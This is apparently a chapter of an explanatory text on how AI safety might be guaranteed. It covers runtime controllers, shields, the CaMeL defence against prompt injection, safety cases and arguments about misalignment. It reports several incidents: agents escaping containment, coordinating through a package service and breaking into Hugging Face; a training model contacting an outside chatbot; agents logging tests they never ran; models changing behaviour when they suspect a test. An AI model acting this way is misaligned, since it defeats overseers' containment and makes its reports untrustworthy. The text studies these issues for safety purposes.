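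### Simplex and a controller that can always take over

Many learned systems can't produce a proof with each output, and nobody could write down everything they should do. A developer may still be able to state what the system must never do and write ordinary code to prevent it.

Lui Sha described the *Simplex architecture* in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex, unverified controller normally runs the machine, with a simple, verified controller as backup. A switch transfers control to the backup before the machine reaches a state from which the backup could no longer keep it safe.

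Suppose a vehicle is driving towards a wall at 20 metres a second. The simple controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and the switch checks the situation every tenth of a second. Between checks, the learned controller could accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared, so the vehicle could reach 20.3 metres a second and travel about 2 metres. Stopping from that speed takes 20.3²/(2 × 5), or about 41.2 metres. The switch must therefore hand control to the simple controller if the wall is less than about 43.2 metres away.

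If the vehicle can stop in time at one check, the rule ensures that it can still do so at the next. This is an invariant, like the one used to prove insertion sort correct, and it holds whatever the learned controller does. However, the switch sometimes takes over when the learned controller would have kept the vehicle safe.

The guarantee also depends on the assumed braking deceleration. If a wet road limited braking to 3 metres per second squared, the vehicle in this example could hit the wall at nearly 13 metres a second, even though the switch's code was correct.

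### Shielding in reinforcement learning

A system that learns by trial and error may act dangerously while learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh and colleagues put a *shield* between the system and its environment. The shield blocks unsafe actions or replaces them with safe ones, both during and after training.

To build a shield, the developer needs a simplified model of which states can follow each action. A program starts with all the states that do not break the safety rule. It removes any state in which every available action could lead outside the remaining set, and repeats this until it has nothing left to remove. Every remaining state has at least one action that is certain to stay within the set, and the shield allows only those actions. If the system starts in one of these states, it never breaks the rule.

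The model must include everything the environment might do, but it doesn't need probabilities or rewards, so it is simpler than the model behind the ACAS X table. It still grows quickly as designers add more quantities, and a cautious model may cause the shield to block useful actions. If the model leaves out a possible event, the shield may allow an action that leads to an accident.

A similar method works inside a network. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) describes layers that give zero probability to any output that breaks a stated constraint. Developers can use this to make a language model produce only text that follows a given grammar. The model then can't return badly formed code, though the code may still do the wrong thing.

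### CaMeL and instructions hidden in data

Language-model agents read emails, web pages and files that may contain instructions from an attacker. In a *prompt injection*, the agent follows these instructions as if they came from its user. Training can make this less common, but it gives no guarantee against attacks the developers didn't think of.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a hand-written defence called CaMeL, which uses two language models. The first receives the user's request but none of the untrusted data, and writes a short program to carry it out. The second extracts information from the untrusted data but can't call any tools. An ordinary program then runs the steps the first model wrote, records where each piece of information came from, and checks every action against a security policy before taking it.

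Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, as recorded in the notes. The first model writes a program that finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, and sends the email. An attacker who has edited the notes can't add a step that deletes files, because the program is already written, but could still change Bob's address. A policy can keep a private document from going to the attacker's address by refusing to send it to any address from an untrusted source, or by asking the user first.

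The guarantee therefore covers which actions the agent may take with which data, but not the quality of the answer, so an attacker can still make a summary of a web page misleading. On AgentDojo, a set of tasks for testing such attacks, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. Someone also has to write the policies, and users may stop reading approval requests if they receive too many.

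CaMeL's guarantee depends on a model of the agent's tools rather than of physics. If the policy treats a shared calendar as trusted when outsiders can add events to it, an attacker can attack through the calendar. Fonseca and colleagues found the same kind of wrong assumption about the software around verified distributed systems.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying this approach to very capable AI. It calls for a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then produce a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof could establish an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than show that harm is impossible.

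The AI could help build all three. It might propose a world model for scientists to examine, and search for a plan or controller together with its proof. Nobody would have to understand the AI's weights, because the guarantee would apply to whatever passes the checker. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes this part of the plan much more plausible than it was in 2024, since proofs of millions of lines are now feasible.

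The other two parts are harder. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof about symbols applies to the physical world only if the symbols describe it accurately. No such description exists for many of the dangers that people worry about most. A biologist can't derive from known laws whether a new DNA sequence would harm people, because that depends on how the whole body works. It is also unclear how to formally define manipulation, or a future that people would be glad to live in.

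The proposal's supporters reply that a world model need not be complete or exact. It can include a range of possibilities wherever knowledge is uncertain, as engineers do when they design a bridge for heavier loads than they expect. A specification can cover only certain serious harms in a limited task and leave out most of what people want. If observations depart from the model, a monitor can switch control to a simpler backup system, much as in Simplex.

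This is a good reply for tasks like controlling a power grid or keeping aircraft apart. The proofs about ACAS X covered every pilot response within stated limits, without predicting which one the pilot would choose. The reply is much less convincing for an AI that talks to people or carries out research. A model that included everything a listener might do after a conversation would allow almost any outcome, so the verifier would have to reject everything useful the AI could say. People could restrict the AI to problems whose answers can be checked, but they would give up many of the uses they want advanced AI for, and would have to persuade other developers to do the same.

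The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded a £59 million programme based on this approach, called Safeguarded AI. Its original plan combined new mathematical tools for world models and proofs, machine learning to use those tools, and trials in areas such as energy and transport. In late 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to fund a dedicated organisation for the machine-learning part, because commercial models were improving so quickly, and shifted the programme towards the mathematical tools. These tools could help people write and check specifications, whichever company's AI does the searching.

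## What the missing guarantees imply for advanced AI

No developer can prove that a leading language model will always behave as intended, and for most of what people want from such models, nobody has written the specification that a proof would need. Some researchers think that nobody should build AI much more capable than people until such a proof is possible, while others expect training and ordinary precautions to be good enough.

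### The argument that AI is grown, not crafted

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that modern AI is grown, not crafted. Developers choose the architecture, the data and the training procedure, but nobody chooses the weights for a reason or understands how they all work together. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers can't ensure what an AI will want. Soares gave an earlier version of the argument in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), and it runs roughly as follows:

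1. People want AI that can achieve difficult results over long periods, such as finding a cure for cancer. An AI that can do this will behave as if it cares about outcomes, whatever happens inside it.
2. Training doesn't make an AI care about what its developers reward. The AI comes to care about various things that went along with the reward in training.
3. By default, these things will include nothing that people value.
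4. Once an AI is powerful enough to overpower people, it will be in a situation that training never included, and people may have no chance to correct a mistake.

Like Hubinger and colleagues, Soares compares this to human evolution. Evolution favoured people who passed on their genes, but it left them with a taste for ice cream only when it is frozen.

The first step is easier to accept now that AI agents plan and carry out long tasks. The second describes a problem that has occurred in CoinRun, though a small change to the training levels greatly reduced it there.

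The third step is much harder to establish. Current models mostly follow their developers' written rules, and many of their known faults, such as cheating on tests, are distortions of what the developers wanted. Soares could reply that a small distortion is enough. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a powerful enough optimiser drives anything people value that is missing from its target to the lowest possible level, even if the target includes many other things they value. But that result assumes the optimiser pursues one fixed criterion to the limit, and nobody has shown that trained language models do this or ever will.

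Soares illustrates the fourth step with a country considering making Bob its dictator. People first make him the mock dictator of a town and watch for abuses of power. This tells them little, because Bob knows that the townspeople can still stop him, and they won't be able to once he commands an army. Tests of an AI have the same weakness. A hand-designed AI would also be untested in a situation where people could no longer stop it, but its designers might have an argument that covers that situation, just as the proof for insertion sort covers lists longer than any yet tried.

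The second and fourth steps give good reason to believe that developers can't currently ensure what a very powerful AI would do. Predicting disaster also requires the third step, where the evidence is weaker. Someone who accepts only the second and fourth steps might still refuse to build such an AI, because the possible loss is so large.

Soares also doubts that more research will solve the problem in time. Anyone who understands an AI well enough to control its aims will probably also see how to make it more capable, so capabilities would stay ahead of control. Regulators would have to tell sound safety plans from unsound ones without a settled theory to judge them by. One objection is that finding a training method that reliably gives an AI good aims may not require the detailed knowledge needed to rebuild the AI more efficiently.

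A commenter on Soares's post pointed to the Wright brothers, who solved the problem of control quickly after they had improved their gliders and replaced unreliable aerodynamic data with their own. AI researchers may likewise need capable systems to study. That approach works as long as people can recover from failures, and Soares expects that at some point they won't be able to.

### How much influence training gives

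The machine-learning researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose hold that training gives people unusually direct influence over a system. Pope thinks the comparison with evolution is misleading, because evolution could shape the brain's learning process and reward circuits but could not set a person's values directly. Early humans also had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution had no way to make them care about it. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the weights that produce an AI's decisions, and a model trained on human writing will already have concepts of what people value.

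Pope explains the taste for ice cream in the same terms. Eating it activates reward circuits, so people learn to seek it out. The lesson for AI is to avoid rewarding bad actions, though Pope admits this may not be easy, especially when developers use learned rewards they don't fully understand.

CoinRun shows that this advice is not sufficient. The network received a reward only for reaching the coin, and it still learned to go somewhere else. Training can also have strong unintended effects, such as the broad misalignment caused by examples of insecure code. Developers can adjust every weight, but they often don't know which adjustments would produce the behaviour they want.

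Paul Christiano has suggested animal breeding as a better comparison for AI training than evolution. Christiano thinks humans carefully bred to be friendly and to accept correction would probably stay that way across the present range of human behaviour, though the method might fail at abilities far beyond it. Like breeders, developers can see what they are getting and change what they select for. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI's goals would include nothing of value, but it doesn't settle what happens when an AI is much more capable than the people training it.

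In 2023 Pope put the chance of doom at around 5 per cent, far lower than Yudkowsky, who considered it nearly certain. But no aviation authority would approve an aircraft with a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone on board. People can accept most of Pope's objections and still want much stronger assurance than training now gives.

### Using AI to design AI

Flint proposes automating design so that it can compete with search. An automated designer would build a system piece by piece and produce an explanation of each piece along the way. Flint points out that it would only have to produce the kinds of system that machine learning now produces, not match everything human designers can do.

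Flint explains in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020) why training a model to explain itself would not be enough. In Flint's example, people have machine learning but not Newton's laws. They train a model on a few hundred days of observations, and it predicts the positions of the planets accurately. They also want to know why the planets move as they do, so they train the model to write an explanation. Nobody knows the right explanation, so the reward can measure only whether the text is short and plausible. Training will therefore favour whatever people find plausible, whether or not it is true.

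Christiano replied that search was badly outperforming design in AI. Christiano thought the main reason for optimism was that the designers might themselves be AI systems, which could use large amounts of computing power. It was unclear whether these systems would beat search.

AI systems can now design some things well, such as Ganesan's adder and the proof checker con-leche, but people could specify both tasks exactly. Telling cats from dogs, one of Flint's examples, has no such specification, and the best systems for it are still trained networks. If an AI designed a program for this task, people would have to decide whether to believe its explanation of how the program works, and a persuasive but false explanation could mislead them, as it could in the example of the planets. They could reduce this risk by testing whether the explanation correctly predicts what happens when someone changes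 part of the program.

Making the code readable may also solve less of the problem than Flint hopes. A commenter on Flint's reply, who studies an AI design whose learning algorithm is hand-written and readable, reported that safety and alignment were still very hard. Even if designers understand every part of an AI when they switch it on, once it has read a book it contains ideas that nobody put there by hand, which makes it more like a system found by search.

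Flint answered that people search for an AI that works, and the AI, once running, searches for explanations and plans. Flint wanted design to play a part in the first search and accepted that the second would probably remain. The commenter agreed that an unreadable learning algorithm would make things even worse, but a readable one still leaves most of the difficulty. Gradient descent is a short, hand-written algorithm, and reading it reveals very little about what a particular network will learn. Designers need an argument that holds whatever the system learns. Shielding provides such an argument for rules about which states a machine must avoid, but nobody has one for honesty.

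### Holding AI to the standard for trusted people

In the exchange with Flint over the sorting network, Rohin Shah argues that AI should meet the standard people set for one another, not perfection. When someone tells a worrying story about AI, Shah suggests replacing the AI in it with a human. If the story then sounds ridiculous, the person telling it should identify a difference between AI and humans that makes it plausible. For instance, a loyal human assistant might stop being loyal after going without food for a long time, but Shah would still be very glad to have one.

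Shah's premises are that an AI must be about as trustworthy as the people who now do such work, and that the system around it must be able to survive its errors. Shah accepts that errors will matter more as people hand more decisions to AI, and that this raises the standard, but not so far that every output has to be correct.

The number of copies also affects the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant takes 100 important actions a day and makes a disastrous mistake once in a million actions. One assistant would make such a mistake about once in 27 years, while a million copies would make about 100 a day. The copies also have the same weights, so an input that misleads one will probably mislead many others, whereas human staff have more varied weaknesses.

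AI agents can also fail together. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they wrote files to an internal service for software packages and used it as a message board. They reached the internet through the same service and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own investigations.

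Shah's standard is reasonable for one assistant with limited access. With large numbers of agents, the surrounding system has to withstand many simultaneous errors, including deliberate attempts to get around its protections. Developers would need strong evidence about that system, which is one reason to verify its hand-written parts.

### Safety cases

Some developers have started to set out arguments that a model's risk is acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured arguments, open to challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. A safety case typically divides its main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The evidence can include engineers' judgement as well as proofs and statistical bounds, so a safety case is usually weaker than a guarantee.

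In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing reinforcement learning on any leading model. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It says new levels of capability bring new complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of the aviation and nuclear industries.

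OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the protections that such an argument would rely on. The company trains models to behave as intended, limits what they can reach, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors what the models do. If one protection fails, another should prevent the harm, reduce it or alert someone.

Take a claim that an agent will not leak private data. Suppose tests suggest that it tries to do so in 1 task in 100, that the sandbox (the restricted environment in which it runs) fails to stop 1 attempt in 100, and that the monitor misses 1 escape in 10. If these failures are independent, data leaks unnoticed in 1 task in 100,000. But an agent trying to leak data may look for gaps in the sandbox and hide from the monitor. The sandbox and monitor could then fail in the same tasks in which the agent tries to leak data. Without assuming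 independence, the three overall failure rates could show only that data leaks unnoticed in at most 1 task in 100. Butler and Finelli found the same difficulty with redundant aircraft software.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because, as 日本時事新聞 reports, it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains its leading models without internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. When staff begin using a model in their work, the model gains access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI then relies less on containment and more on the model's alignment, along with classifiers and monitoring, even though the model can now do more damage.

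A failure in September 2026 shows what monitoring can add. A model in training used a badly configured internet service to send a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. The company can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but this wouldn't have saved much time in September if people had still needed hours to decide. The system now also stops a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet, which removes that delay for this kind of failure.

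A safety case is more convincing if someone other than its author has checked it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work inside the company to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The assessors can look for weak evidence and missing assumptions, but unlike a proof checker they can't establish that the conclusion follows.

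### When a model suspects that it is being tested

Much of the evidence for a safety case comes from measured failure rates. In an invented example, a developer tests a model in a deliberately weakened sandbox. The model uses files from outside it in 3 per cent of scenarios, compared with 40 per cent for the developer's previous model.

Such a drop would be a large improvement, but 3 per cent is still about one scenario in 33. If the scenarios were independent, the chance of at least one violation would reach a half after 23 of them. The rate in ordinary use could be much lower, because the developer weakened the sandbox on purpose. Even so, the developer would still have to include the sandbox in the argument.

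Some models write in their reasoning that they may be in a test, which makes all such rates harder to interpret. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, use no longer resembles testing, and a statistical bound from the tests may not hold. Suppose a model passes n tests and suspects a test in a share s of them. Only (1 − s)n of the tests show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, so the rule of three puts its failure rate in that condition below about

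3 / [(1 − s)n]

If the model passes 3,000 tests, the usual upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1 per cent. If it mentioned in 90 per cent of them that it might be in a test, only the other 300 count as evidence, and the bound rises to 1 per cent. Even this bound assumes that the model did not suspect a test in those 300 without mentioning it, and that they are typical of real use.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave just as well when it has no such suspicion. It can consider the possibility of a test and then act as it would have anyway. It may also suspect a test during real work, in which case its good behaviour might carry over. But developers have to establish that the model behaves well outside tests, and more tests of the same kind will not show this, because the model is likely to suspect those too.

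Developers can make tests more realistic. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI replays records of its staff's real coding work to see how a new model tends to behave. Developers can also compare how a model behaves when it does and doesn't suspect a test, and monitor it in use. Monitoring doesn't require tests that resemble real use, but it finds failures only after the model has had a chance to cause harm. A proof that a sandbox blocks an action holds regardless of what the model believes about its situation.

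### AI that does AI research

When people find a system by search, they still choose the space of candidates, the examples, the score and the search procedure. As AI takes over AI research, it will increasingly make these choices too. People would then have to trust one system found by search to judge how to find the next.

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that reasoning models can carry out research projects and collaborate with people and with each other. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem. A proof checker can test a mathematical result however many agents worked on it, but most results in AI research don't come with a proof.

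An AI's account of its own work may also be false, as when agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine logged tests that they had never run. If an AI claims to have found a better training method, other people can rerun the experiment and measure the gain. Claims about safety are often harder to check. If an AI reports that it has found a way to make its successor honest, a high score on honesty tests won't prove the claim, particularly if the successor recognises the tests. Developers would then struggle to tell real solutions from false ones, as Soares expects regulators to.

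Delegating research could therefore improve capabilities faster than safety, because an AI can test thousands of ideas for improving capabilities against a clear measure of performance. Some safety work has clear measures too. Claude has written verified software, and the agents in Tigges and colleagues' study described neurons in ways that other models could test. Developers can delegate this kind of work with more confidence than research whose results they can judge only by reading the AI's report.

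Faster research also leaves less time to test each model before the next one replaces it. Pachocki calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination as AI becomes more capable. Without coordination, a company that waits for better evidence may fall behind one that doesn't. Proofs about sandboxes and other hand-written protections are easier to keep up to date. A proof that makes no assumptions about the model inside still holds when developers replace the model, although a more capable model may be better at finding weaknesses the proof doesn't cover.
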